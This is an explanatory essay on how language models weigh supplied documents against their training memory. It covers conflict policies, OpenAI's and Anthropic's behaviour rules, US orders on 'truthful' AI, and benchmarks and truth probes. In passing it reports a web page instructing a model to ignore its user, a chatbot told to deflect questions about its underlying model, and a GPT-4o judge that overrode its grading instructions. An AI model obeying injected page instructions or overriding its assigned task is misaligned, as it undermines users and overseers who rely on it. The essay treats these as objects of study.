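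Claude's first reply was out of date too. According to WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, it answered that this "hasn't happened as of my knowledge cutoff in January 2025". That claim is true by any standard if it is judged as of January 2025. Claude then searched the web, listed ten news sources and summarized the morning's events.

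## Rules for deciding which source prevails

A conflict policy determines which source prevails when a document contradicts a model's memory. The same policy can give a right answer with one document and a wrong one with another.

### Four policies and two documents

Suppose two users ask questions in December 2026, each with a document attached. The first asks where the latest Summer Olympics took place and attaches the Mars document. This time the model's training data run to June 2026, so its memory gives the right answer, Paris. The second asks who directs the charity from the earlier example and attaches a staff page from October 2026, which correctly names Chen. Here the model's training data end in early 2024, when Baker was director.

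| Policy | Mars document | New staff page |
|---|---|---|
| The document always wins | Mars (wrong) | Chen (right) |
| Memory always wins | Paris (right) | Baker (wrong) |
| The better-supported source wins | Paris, if the model recognises how unlikely the document's claim is | Chen, if the model allows for the age of its own information |
| The answer reports both with their sources | Mars according to the document, Paris according to the training data | Chen according to the October 2026 page, Baker according to training data from early 2024 |

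Liu and colleagues use the first policy in their Freedonia example, where they assume that the retrieved documents are factually correct. Following the documents is safe under that assumption, but the assumption is false for the Mars document. The policy also lets anyone who can edit a retrieved page choose the model's answer. It still suits summaries and questions about the text itself.

Giving memory priority protects users from false documents, but it makes retrieval useless whenever a document would change the answer. A developer might accept that for a few settled facts, such as the boiling point of water, but not for the names of office-holders.

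### Weighing the sources with Bayes' rule

The third policy requires a way to compare the sources. Bayes' rule gives one, because it specifies how far new evidence should change a probability. Let m be the probability that the model's remembered answer is right, and r the share of documents that are right. If only two answers are possible and the document names the other one, the probability that the document is right is:

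P = r(1 − m) / [r(1 − m) + (1 − r)m]

Suppose m is 95 per cent and r is 90 per cent. Out of 1,000 such questions, memory is right on 950 and wrong on 50. The documents wrongly contradict memory on 95 of the 950 and correct it on 45 of the 50. The document is therefore right in 45 of 140 disagreements, which raises the probability of its answer from 5 per cent to about 32 per cent. The model should keep its own answer but lower its confidence from 95 per cent to about 68 per cent.

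If the remembered answer has only a 60 per cent chance of being right, the document is right in 360 of 420 disagreements. The probability that the document's answer is right rises from 40 per cent to about 86 per cent, so the model should adopt it.

With two possible answers, the rule amounts to following whichever source is more likely to be right. This can give more correct answers than always following the same source. Suppose a model's memory is 95 per cent reliable on half the questions and 60 per cent on the rest, while the documents are 90 per cent reliable on both halves. Always following memory gives 77.5 per cent correct answers, and always following the documents gives 90 per cent. Following the more reliable source for each question gives 92.5 per cent.

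The calculation assumes that the model's confidence is calibrated and that errors in the document are independent of errors in the model's memory. If the model learned a mistake from the same website that supplied the document, agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right. Documents can also share errors with each other. If two independent pages give the same answer and contradict one the model remembers with 95 per cent confidence, the probability that the pages are right rises to 81 per cent, but if one page copied the other, it stays at 32 per cent.

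The assumption of a single alternative matters less if a document's errors are spread evenly across the wrong answers. With ten equally likely alternatives, the probability of the document's answer then rises to 31 per cent. But the alternatives are rarely equally likely. If the model initially gives Mars a one-in-a-million chance, a document that is right 90 per cent of the time raises this only to about nine in a million.

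The charity example must also account for time. The model may assign a 95 per cent probability to Baker having been the director in early 2024, but the user is asking about December 2026. If one director in five leaves each year, the chance that Baker is still director is only about 50 per cent. If we treat Chen as the only alternative, the new page raises Chen's probability from 50 to 90 per cent. A model that did not adjust for the elapsed time would keep the wrong name.

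Models may lack the estimates this policy needs. In tests by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5 claimed to know far fewer facts than it could identify, and the models Ahmed and colleagues tested made little use of the dates printed on documents. A developer could estimate r by checking a sample of retrieved pages, but an average for the whole collection would treat an official register and a satirical website alike.

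### What attribution changes

The statement "The report says X" can be true when X is false. Attributing a claim about the Olympics to a document makes it a claim about the document, so the evaluator has to check what the document contains. Every statement produced under the fourth policy can therefore be true in both test cases, even though one of the documents is false.

In an early experiment, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (*Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, 2023) attributed a passage to a speaker to make models follow it. They put the passage in quotation marks after "Bob said" and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". They reasoned that a model can often answer a factual question from memory but has to read the passage to find out what Bob thinks.

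The researchers used Longpre and colleagues' method of swapping names in passages, and kept only questions that the model had answered correctly without a passage. The table gives the memorization ratio (how often the model kept its learned answer) as a percentage.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 35.2 | 44.6 |
| Question adds "based on the given text" | 16.6 | 26.4 |
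| "Bob said" | 11.0 | 16.4 |
| "Bob said", with an instruction | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| Passage and question, with counterfactual examples | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| "Bob said", with an instruction and counterfactual examples | 3.0 | 5.2 |

The counterfactual examples, up to 16 sample questions with altered passages and answers based on those passages, had a larger effect than mentioning Bob. Examples with unaltered passages raised GPT-3.5's ratio to 53.3 per cent, perhaps because memory and passage agreed in them, so they did not show the model that it should follow the passage over memory. The "Bob said" wording helped much less in identifying the relationship between two names in a text, where it reduced GPT-3.5's ratio only from 22.5 to 20.5 per cent.

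Zhou and colleagues introduce the problem with a passage that names Elon Musk as the chief executive of Twitter. GPT-3.5 answers "Jack Dorsey" from outdated memory. Their experiment, however, used false passages, so the lower ratio doesn't show better judgement about which passages to trust.

The prompt also changes the question to one about Bob's opinion, so a model that answers with the substituted name is correct. But if an application then removes the reference to Bob and shows only the name, the user sees a false answer to the original question about the world.

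Attribution is useful when it helps readers judge a claim. "The October 2026 staff page names Chen" tells them where the name came from and how recent it is. "My training data name Baker" is less useful, because a model usually can't identify the page it learned from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user asking why one company wants to buy another. The recommended answer describes what reports suggest and adds that neither company has officially confirmed it. OpenAI rejects both an answer that states the motive as fact and one that dismisses everything as speculation.

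A model that has good grounds for a conclusion avoids the question if it only reports what each source says. "The document gives Mars and other sources give Paris" is accurate but suggests that the matter is open. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements and treats deliberate vagueness to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. A better reply is "Paris; the attached document gives Mars, which is wrong." If reliable sources disagree, as they did over the date of Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, reporting both versions may be the best answer.

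### What OpenAI and Anthropic prescribe

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. The table compares the Spec's October 2025 edition with Anthropic's January 2026 constitution.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | All factual claims about the world should be correct | Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true |
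| Supplied documents | Instructions inside them have no authority by default | Instructions inside them are information, not commands, and Claude should be sceptical of unreliable content |
| Uncertainty | The model should look for more information, hedge or say that it can't answer confidently | Claude's confidence should match the evidence, even if official bodies disagree |
| Role-play and fiction | False statements are acceptable if a reasonable user wouldn't expect the truth | Honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, not performative ones |
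| A business asks for a falsehood | Explicit instructions can override the default rule against lying | A business may not have Claude give users false information that could deceive them |

OpenAI's rule on factual claims uses the standard of factuality. Anthropic's is an honesty rule, as Evans and colleagues use the term, because it compares a statement with what the model believes rather than with context, training data or reality. A model that sincerely answers "Tokyo" because its information is old says something false without breaking the rule. Anthropic's separate calibration requirement partly addresses this, since a model that has the current date should be less confident in an old answer. OpenAI also has an honesty rule, which forbids deliberate falsehoods and withholding important information, so the two documents are more alike than their rules on factual claims suggest.

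The rules about instructions in documents stop a model from obeying a web page that tells it to ignore the user, but they do not settle factual conflicts, because a claim such as "the Games took place on Mars" is not an instruction. For factual questions, OpenAI tells its models to rely on evidence from reliable sources and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. Anthropic gives the example of a model that trusts a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but is sceptical of low-quality websites. Both approaches resemble the third policy, although neither includes the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires.

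One of OpenAI's examples shows how hard it can be to compare sources. A user asks for the population of Paraguay. OpenAI approves an answer that gives a web-sourced estimate of 6,972,807 as of January 2025. The answer cites the website and the United Nations data behind its figure. OpenAI rejects an answer of 6,109,644, from the 2022 census, because that figure is probably out of date. But growth of 14 per cent in under three years is implausibly fast, so the two figures probably also differ in method. The newer figure isn't necessarily better, and a user would learn more from seeing both with their sources.

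OpenAI ranks a confident right answer first, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one. This ranking favours abstention over error, unlike tests that give no credit for "I don't know". But the ranking alone can't determine when a model should abstain, because it is uncertain in advance whether an answer is right. That decision also requires a judgement of how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. OpenAI addresses this in general terms, saying that models should be more explicit about uncertainty when mistakes could cause serious harm.

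Anthropic defines a sincere assertion as a genuine first-person claim that something is true. In a performative assertion, both parties know that the words don't directly express the speaker's own views. Role-play and persuasive essays requested by the user are performative. Claude may also explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes clear that the answer is about the practice. By the same reasoning, if a user asks for a summary of the Mars document, "the Games took place on Mars" reports the document's contents and is not Claude's own claim about the Olympics.

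OpenAI's test of what a reasonable user expects gives the same result in ordinary fiction. For example, it allows a model to invent government statistics for a satirical article. The two standards could give different results when a user misunderstands the situation. Suppose a model playing Dr Watson recommends brandy for a snakebite, and a user who has been bitten takes the advice seriously. Under Anthropic's definition, the advice isn't clearly performative, because the user doesn't realise it is part of an act. Under OpenAI's test, it might be acceptable if a reasonable user would have recognised the fiction. Both companies have other rules against causing harm, and Anthropic also calls for care with questions about alternative medicine.

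Their rules on commercial personas differ more clearly. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business builds a chatbot called Fred on GPT-4 and tells it to deflect or say it doesn't know if users ask about the underlying model. OpenAI approves the reply "I'm not sure", but warns businesses that misleading people may violate its usage policies. Anthropic lets a business call its chatbot Aria and keep the underlying model secret, but Claude must never directly deny being Claude. Fred's reply fails a test of factuality if the evaluator extracts the claim that the chatbot doesn't know what it is, whereas a reply that declines to confirm or deny the underlying model makes no such claim.

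These documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the specification. The specification also changes. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

### Official rules about "truthful" AI

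President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets conditions for the language models that US federal agencies buy. Its first principle is "truth-seeking". Models must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis", put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second principle is ideological neutrality, which Emerging Technology Observatory's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) summarises as requiring developers not to intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs. It adds that the order mainly applies to the government and allows exceptions for national security systems.

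The truth-seeking principle implies factuality. A model that answered a factual question by repeating a false claim from a document would violate the principle, even if the answer was faithful to the document. The principle covers requests for factual information or analysis, so it still allows fiction.

The order's stated purpose is to protect people who rely on AI from ideological biases that make its output less accurate, according to the text reproduced in George Mason University's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, Executive Order 14319* (2025). Supporters can reasonably argue that a government should not pay for a model that changes historical facts to serve a social agenda. But AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) reported that the order encourages technology companies to censor their chatbots and likened it to China's state-driven approach.

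Both concerns depend partly on who decides which answers count as correct. An agency can check the date of a battle against established records, but on a contested question it might treat the government's current position as the truth. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should follow the evidence even where official bodies disagree, and an evaluator who used official positions as the standard would mark such answers wrong. Evans and colleagues discussed this risk of political capture, which here comes with added pressure because the government is also the customer.

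The second order uses the word differently. Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), dated 11 December 2025, concerns state laws on AI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, including any that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs". The order also gave the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, 90 days to explain how the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices applies to AI and when it overrides state law. Both deadlines fell in March 2026.

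Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), thinks the phrase may refer to the Colorado AI Act, a state law against algorithmic discrimination, the unfair treatment of groups of people by automated systems. The law firm ZwillGen reads the order as treating such laws as requirements to alter truthful outputs and so to deceive. It calls this a notable reversal because the commission's earlier guidance had treated algorithmic bias itself as a legal risk for companies.

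Whether such a law alters a truthful output depends on the standard of truth applied. Suppose an employer trains a model on its past hiring decisions, and the model gives women lower scores than equally qualified men. The scores may accurately predict whom the employer would have hired in the past, which resembles training-data consistency. But they are wrong as estimates of how well the applicants would do the job, so correcting them would make the output more truthful by the standard of factuality.

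The order's supporters have a stronger case when a model's estimates are also accurate by that second measure. If a law required a company to change accurate estimates so that two groups received equal average scores, the new figures would mislead users who took them for the model's best estimates. Defenders of the law might reply that fairness justifies some loss of accuracy, or that the company could disclose the adjustment. They would be defending a goal other than truthfulness, whereas the correction in the hiring example serves both fairness and truthfulness.

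## How the choice of standard changes evaluation results

Suppose two systems each summarize the same document in ten claims. The document supports seven of system A's claims, including one that is false because the document is wrong. System A added the other three from memory, and they are true. The document supports all ten of system B's claims, but two of them repeat the document's errors.

| System | Supported and true | Supported but false | True but unsupported | Context-faithfulness | Factuality |
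|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

B wins on context-faithfulness by ten to seven, and A wins on factuality by nine to eight. Let S be the number of claims that the document supports, E the number of those that are false, and T the number of true claims that the document doesn't support. The number of true claims, F, is then:

F = S − E + T

This gives 7 − 1 + 3 = 9 for A and 10 − 2 + 0 = 8 for B. The two standards give the same score whenever E equals T, for instance when the document is accurate and the system adds no true facts. A test with only accurate documents keeps E at zero, so it can't show how a system handles errors in a source.

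The ranking also depends on how the evaluator combines the verdicts. If one bad claim fails the whole summary, B still beats A on context-faithfulness, but both fail on factuality. If the evaluator averages the two scores, B wins nine to eight. A wins only if factuality gets more than three quarters of the weight.

### True additions in news summaries

Two studies, from 2020 and 2021, measured how often real systems add true facts to news summaries. The systems are long obsolete, so the figures are of historical interest.

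Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles from XSum, a collection that treats each article's opening sentence as a summary of the rest. Three annotators read the journalist's sentence and the summaries by four programs, and marked any words that the article didn't support. If a program's summary had unsupported words, annotators then used the article, Wikipedia or Google to decide whether the whole summary was true. A summary counted as true only if all three annotators agreed that it was. The table gives percentages of the 500 summaries from each source.

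| Writer | Article supports everything | Unsupported content, but true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BertS2S | 26.9 | 7.8 | 34.7 |
| PtGen | 24.7 | 2.6 | 27.3 |
| Journalists | 23.1 | Not checked | – |
| TConvS2S | 21.5 | 5.4 | 26.9 |
| TranS2S | 20.7 | 4.6 | 25.3 |

The journalists rank third on strict context-faithfulness, behind two programs, because their sentences often contain details that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, which few readers would consider a fault. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' sentences were true, and on that assumption the journalists would easily rank first on factuality.

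Maynez and colleagues therefore argued that hallucinations are acceptable if they improve a summary and are factual "with respect to the document and the associated background knowledge". In one example, an article about a coming election for mayor of London doesn't give the year, and the journalist's summary correctly adds 2016. They compare such additions to the knowledge of the game that makes a sports report engaging.

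The programs' additions were rarely true. Of the summaries with unsupported content, annotators judged 3 per cent of PtGen's and 11 per cent of BertS2S's to be true. Accepting true additions reversed one comparison. BertS2S added outside information to slightly more summaries than PtGen, 64.1 per cent against 63.3, but to fewer when the true ones are not counted, 57.5 per cent against 61.1. However, the original gap was only four summaries, so the two programs had been almost level.

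The second check did not test factuality alone either. Annotators had to reject any summary that contradicted the article, even if the summary corrected a mistake in it, which amounts to assuming that E was zero.

In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) found a much larger share of true additions by looking at single details. They labelled 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 XSum summaries written by BART, a stronger model. One article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and BART wrote "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name are correct but don't appear in the article.

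| Type of detail | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The article supports it | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Unsupported, and false or impossible to verify | 421 | 14.8% |
| Taken from the article but misused | 55 | 1.9% |

About 51 per cent of the 862 additions were true, as were 48 per cent of all unsupported details, including misused ones. Accepting true additions therefore raises BART's score from 68 to 83 per cent.

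The results differ from the earlier study's partly because the two studies score different units. If a summary adds a correct first name and a wrong date, Cao and colleagues count one true addition and one false one, while Maynez and colleagues count one false summary. BART may also have learned more facts than the older programs.

Cao and colleagues also showed that a checker can be good at applying one standard and much worse at applying the other. Checking whether a detail appears in the article correctly identified hallucinations 93 per cent of the time, but was 81 per cent accurate at separating true details from false ones. Their checker also compares the probability a language model assigns to the detail with and without the article. It raised accuracy on truth to 91 per cent and left accuracy on hallucination almost unchanged.

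### The same conflict posed as different tasks

In *Task Matters*, researchers at Johns Hopkins University changed which answer counted as correct while keeping the conflict between a passage and a model's memory fixed. They used questions for which existing datasets list more than one acceptable answer, such as what the most common occupation is in the village of Kodimunai. They asked each model whether each answer was right, using several wordings, and kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the alternative.

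Suppose a model normally answers that most residents fish for a living, and the researchers give it a passage in which many work in IT, medicine and other professions. The correct answer depends on the task.

| Task | What the model has to do | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Copy the sentence that answers the question | The sentence about IT and medicine |
| Context only | Answer from the passage alone | IT and medicine |
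| Memory only | Ignore the passage and give its own belief | Fishing |
| Context and memory | Combine the passage with its own knowledge | Both |
| Two passages | Answer from one passage for each side | Both |

The plausible contradictions came from the original datasets. GPT-4o created the implausible ones by rewriting passages to defy common knowledge. In one rewritten passage, a dance party caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars.

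In the memory-only task, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 per cent when the passage agreed with its belief. It scored 33.7 per cent when the passage plausibly contradicted that belief, even though the prompt told it to ignore the passage, and 71.8 per cent when the contradiction was implausible. The model apparently relied on the passage more when the contradiction was plausible.

The answer key is GPT-5.2's own earlier belief, so the low score doesn't mean that the model gave false answers two thirds of the time. The datasets list the plausible alternative as acceptable too. A model that switches from fishing to IT has disobeyed the instruction, but its new answer may be as defensible as the old one. This may help explain why GPT-5.5 obeyed a similar instruction much more reliably in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, where most questions had only one right answer.

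GPT-5.2 also made the opposite mistake. In the context-only task, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that matched its belief. The table shows scores on both tasks, in per cent, for three of the open-weight models. In the third column of figures, the researchers have added an explanation of why the plausible passage's answer is right. In the fourth, the passage contradicts the model's belief with an implausible answer.

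| Model and task | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Plausible, with explanation | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, context only | 87.4 | 70.2 | 85.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, memory only | 76.7 | 25.7 | 4.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, context only | 78.8 | 47.2 | 57.4 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, memory only | 82.8 | 48.5 | 28.1 | 62.5 |
| OLMo2-13B, context only | 25.9 | 16.0 | 20.2 | 4.8 |
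| OLMo2-13B, memory only | 57.5 | 31.6 | 18.0 | 50.4 |

When the passage plausibly contradicts the model's memory, the larger Qwen model scores 23 points higher than the smaller one if the passage is the standard, and 23 points lower if memory is the standard. The comparison is rough because each model had its own set of questions, chosen to fit its beliefs.

Whether the explanations appeared to help depended on the standard. They raised context-only scores for four of the five open-weight models but lowered memory-only scores for all five. A developer who ran only the context-only test would adopt them. Repeating the passage to match the length of the explained version also helped in the context-only task, and it distracted the models less than the explanations did when they were supposed to use memory. In the tasks that required both answers, however, the remaining mistakes tended to favor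 whichever answer appeared more often.

Scores on those tasks can overstate how often a model finds both correct answers, because they use F1, which gives partial credit. A model that names only one of two correct answers gets 67 out of 100. With one passage on each side and a plausible contradiction, Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.2 but chose exactly the two right answers only 1.3 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7, and it may also have named just one answer in most cases.

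The researchers report that stronger or weaker instructions don't change the overall pattern, but their figures for Mistral-7B don't fit that claim. In the main context-only results, the model scored 65.3 per cent with agreeing passages and 28.5 per cent with plausible contradictions. In the test of instructions, the corresponding scores with the neutral wording were 44.8 and 57.5 per cent, so contradictions appeared to help.

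### Judges that use their own knowledge

*Task Matters* mostly uses multiple-choice questions, because the researchers had noticed that judge models graded free-text answers unreliably when the answers conflicted with what the judge knew. To measure this, they had two people and GPT-4o grade 50 answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that chance alone would produce:

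κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching grades, and p_e is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement between the two people was 0.90, and GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.79.

One disagreement was over a question that asked whether people can treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist. The supplied passage recommended filing down the tooth with sandpaper and applying motor oil, and the answer key was "Yes". A model repeated the passage's advice. GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although its instructions were not to check facts and to accept false details if the main answer was right.

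A person with a toothache would be better off with GPT-4o's verdict, but the test was supposed to measure agreement with the key, and a score that sometimes reflects agreement and sometimes safety is hard to interpret. In the two-system example, a judge that decided every claim from its own accurate knowledge would give A nine points and B eight on a test of context-faithfulness, so the test would be mislabeled and its ranking would be wrong.

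Fifty answers are too few to show how common the problem is. If chance would produce matching grades 40 per cent of the time, kappas of 0.90 and 0.79 correspond to 94 and 87 per cent agreement, a difference of about three answers. The researchers examined the disagreements but did not report how many came from the judge relying on its own knowledge. Lee and colleagues' later work on judges that disregard a supplied answer key is stronger evidence that the bias is real.

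*Task Matters* suggests that more advanced judges may be worse, but this is speculative. The suggestion rests partly on GPT-5.2's steep fall in the memory-only task, where the model followed the passage too much. A biased judge makes the opposite error of following the passage too little. The 31-point gap in the context-only task is more relevant, but the study did not test GPT-5.2 as a judge.

### Four tests and one average

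*The FACTS Leaderboard* makes it possible to compare the same models under different standards. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) announced it that December with results for 15 models on four tests:

- Grounding supplies a document of up to 32,000 tokens and tells the model to use nothing else. This tests context-faithfulness.
- Parametric asks 2,104 factual questions without web search, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*.
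- Search asks 1,884 questions that usually require several steps, and gives every model the same search tool. One asks for the sum of three Olympic boxers' birth years.
- Multimodal asks about images, such as the genus of a butterfly in a photograph.

The table shows scores in per cent for five models, with their ranks among the 15.

| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search | Average of all four tests |
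|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 (4th) | 76.4 (1st) | 83.8 (1st) | 68.8 (1st) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 (1st) | 63.2 (2nd) | 63.9 (13th) | 62.1 (2nd) |
| o3 | 36.2 (14th) | 57.1 (4th) | 74.8 (4th) | 52.0 (5th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 (2nd) | 30.7 (9th) | 60.0 (15th) | 50.4 (8th) |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 (7th) | 16.0 (14th) | 67.9 (7th) | 45.9 (12th) |

Gemini 2.5 Flash came second on grounding and last on search, while o3 came second to last on grounding and fourth on search. Their averages are less than two points apart, but someone choosing a model to summarize contracts would want Flash, and someone who needs a research assistant would probably want o3.

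The average is the accuracy we would expect if a quarter of all requests came from each test. There is no evidence that users' requests have this mix. Raising the weight of grounding from 25 to 29 per cent, and dividing the rest equally among the other tests, would be enough to put Flash ahead of o3.

An average can also rise when one of the scores in it falls. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the error rate fell by 55 per cent on search and 35 per cent on parametric questions, and Google DeepMind highlighted both improvements. But the grounding score fell from 74.2 to 69.0, which means about a fifth more failures and is a larger change than the margins of error. The average still rose by almost seven points. The newer version was probably worse for a company that uses the model only to answer questions from its own documents.

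Gemini 3 Pro scores 69.0 per cent on grounding, where it answers from a document, and 83.8 per cent when it answers with a search engine. We can't conclude that it is less reliable with a document, because the two tests grade responses differently. A grounding response can run to many paragraphs, and it fails if it contains one unsupported claim or is accurate but too vague to help. A search response only has to contain one short correct answer.

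The developers also selected difficult questions differently for each test. For the parametric test, they kept only questions that five open-weight models had all failed. For the search test, they removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, which may have put that model at a disadvantage and contributed to its last place.

The models' ranking can change again depending on how the evaluator treats abstention. GPT-5 mini declined to answer 68 per cent of the parametric questions, so its score was about half that of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 mini answered 50 per cent correctly, compared with 32 per cent for Flash.

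### What changed when FACTS replaced its judges

In Google DeepMind's (2024) grounding test, judge models decide which responses pass. The first version had 1,719 examples, and the top score at release was 83.6 per cent. A year later, the top score on the second version was 74.2 per cent. The prompts were the same, but the developers had replaced all three judges with two newer ones and revised the judges' instructions.

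People rated 320 responses, accepting 252 and rejecting 68, and possible judges were compared with these ratings. The published accuracy figures are enough to calculate how many responses each judge passed.

| Judge | Version | Passed, of 252 that people accepted | Passed, of 68 that people rejected | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | First | 249 | 58 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | First | 223 | 48 | 85% |
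| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | First | 198 | 49 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Second | 210 | 35 | 77% |
| GPT-5 | Second | 183 | 22 | 64% |

The old judges would have given the same responses an average score of 86 per cent and the new judges 70 per cent, while people gave them 79 per cent. The change of judges could therefore explain the whole drop in the top score, even if no model became worse at using documents. The new judges catch more unsupported claims, but GPT-5 also rejects more than a quarter of the responses that people accept.

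Both new judges are also among the models being evaluated, and they ranked second and third on grounding. The developers use more than one judge because models tend to favour their own output. Averaging two judges' scores halves the effect of this bias on the score each judge receives but doesn't remove it.

Among newer entries, too, different models lead on different tests. In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed GPT-5.2 first on grounding with 76.2 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on search with 85.6. This newsletter is a secondary source, and its list may have been incomplete, because the highest average it gives, 67.7, is lower than Gemini 3 Pro's score from December.

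GPT-5.2 ranks first on grounding in FACTS but loses 31 points in the context-only task of *Task Matters*. The FACTS documents come from the web and, unlike FaithEval's counterfactual passages, were not altered to contradict what models learned in training. A model can do very well on ordinary documents and still depart from a text that contradicts its training, so the grounding score is weak evidence about how GPT-5.2 would handle the Mars document.

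## What internal measurements of truth respond to

All the tests described so far grade what a model writes. If a model answers "Mars", its score doesn't show whether the model treats the document's claim as true or only repeats it. Some researchers look for the difference in the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads a text. Their measurements also depend on a standard of truth, and it can be hard to tell which one.

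### How to build a truth probe

A truth probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations and predicts whether a statement is true. To build one, researchers collect sentences and label them true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France". They run each sentence through the model and record the activations at one layer, often at the last token, when the model has processed the whole sentence. The activations for each sentence are a list of thousands of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. The researchers then look for a direction that separates the true sentences from the false ones, and test it on new sentences.

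Mass-mean probing uses the direction from the average false sentence to the average true one. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, write it as:

θ = (mean activation of true statements) − (mean activation of false statements)

p(x) = σ(θ · x)

Here x is the activation for a new statement, θ · x measures how far it lies along the direction θ, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with averages of (1, −0.5) for true statements and (−1, 0.5) for false ones. Then θ is (2, −1). For a new statement at (0.5, −0.5), θ · x = 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

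This method needs labels, so the probe inherits the standard of whoever wrote them. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and collaborators developed, does without labels. It pairs each statement, x⁺, with its negation, x⁻, and looks for a direction along which the two scores sum to one:

p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) = 1

A useless probe that gives every statement a score of 0.5 also meets this condition. CCS therefore minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over all the pairs:

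loss = [1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The first term penalises inconsistent scores and the second penalises indecision. Scores of 0.9 for a true statement and 0.8 for its negation give a loss of 1.13, two scores of 0.5 give 0.25, and scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01. But the loss is also 0.01 if the true statement gets 0.1 and its negation 0.9, so the method doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true".

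### What else a probe could track

Other properties of a statement can satisfy the same condition. If most people believe a statement, they usually reject its negation, and the same is true of a single character. Schouten and colleagues discuss two critiques from 2023 that raise this problem. Levinstein and Herrmann argued that a probe might identify commonly held beliefs, and found that earlier probes failed on negated versions of their data. Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any CCS probe there is an arbitrary probe with the same loss, so a low loss isn't evidence that a probe has found truth. They also warned that a probe may recover what a person mentioned in the text would believe.

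Labels only partly solve this problem. Researchers usually choose simple, uncontroversial facts that almost everyone believes, so a probe for common belief would do just as well on them as a probe for truth. Popular myths can help separate the two. If a probe gives a high score to the claim that people use only 10 per cent of their brains, it is probably measuring common belief. A low score is harder to interpret, because the training text also contains many corrections of this myth.

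In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation of why models have such directions. They trained a very small model on data in which true statements appeared near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. The model first memorized individual facts, then learned to separate true statements from false ones because this helped it predict the text that followed. Experiments on pretrained language models supported this explanation. A direction formed this way depends on which statements occur together in the training data, so it may reflect consistency with that data more than factuality. For example, a myth that often appears on otherwise accurate pages could end up on the "true" side.

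Truth directions may also work only for some kinds of statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found them reliable mainly for facts that a model can recall, and unreliable when it must compute intermediate results. Probes on early layers seemed to capture surface features and generalised poorly. Asking the model to judge whether a statement is correct changed the direction and could make probes generalise better to recalled facts.

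The best evidence that a probe can follow a character's beliefs comes from *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B's activations as the model processed each possible answer to yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" At first the probe separated right answers from wrong ones cleanly. After the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers, the probe scored the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones.

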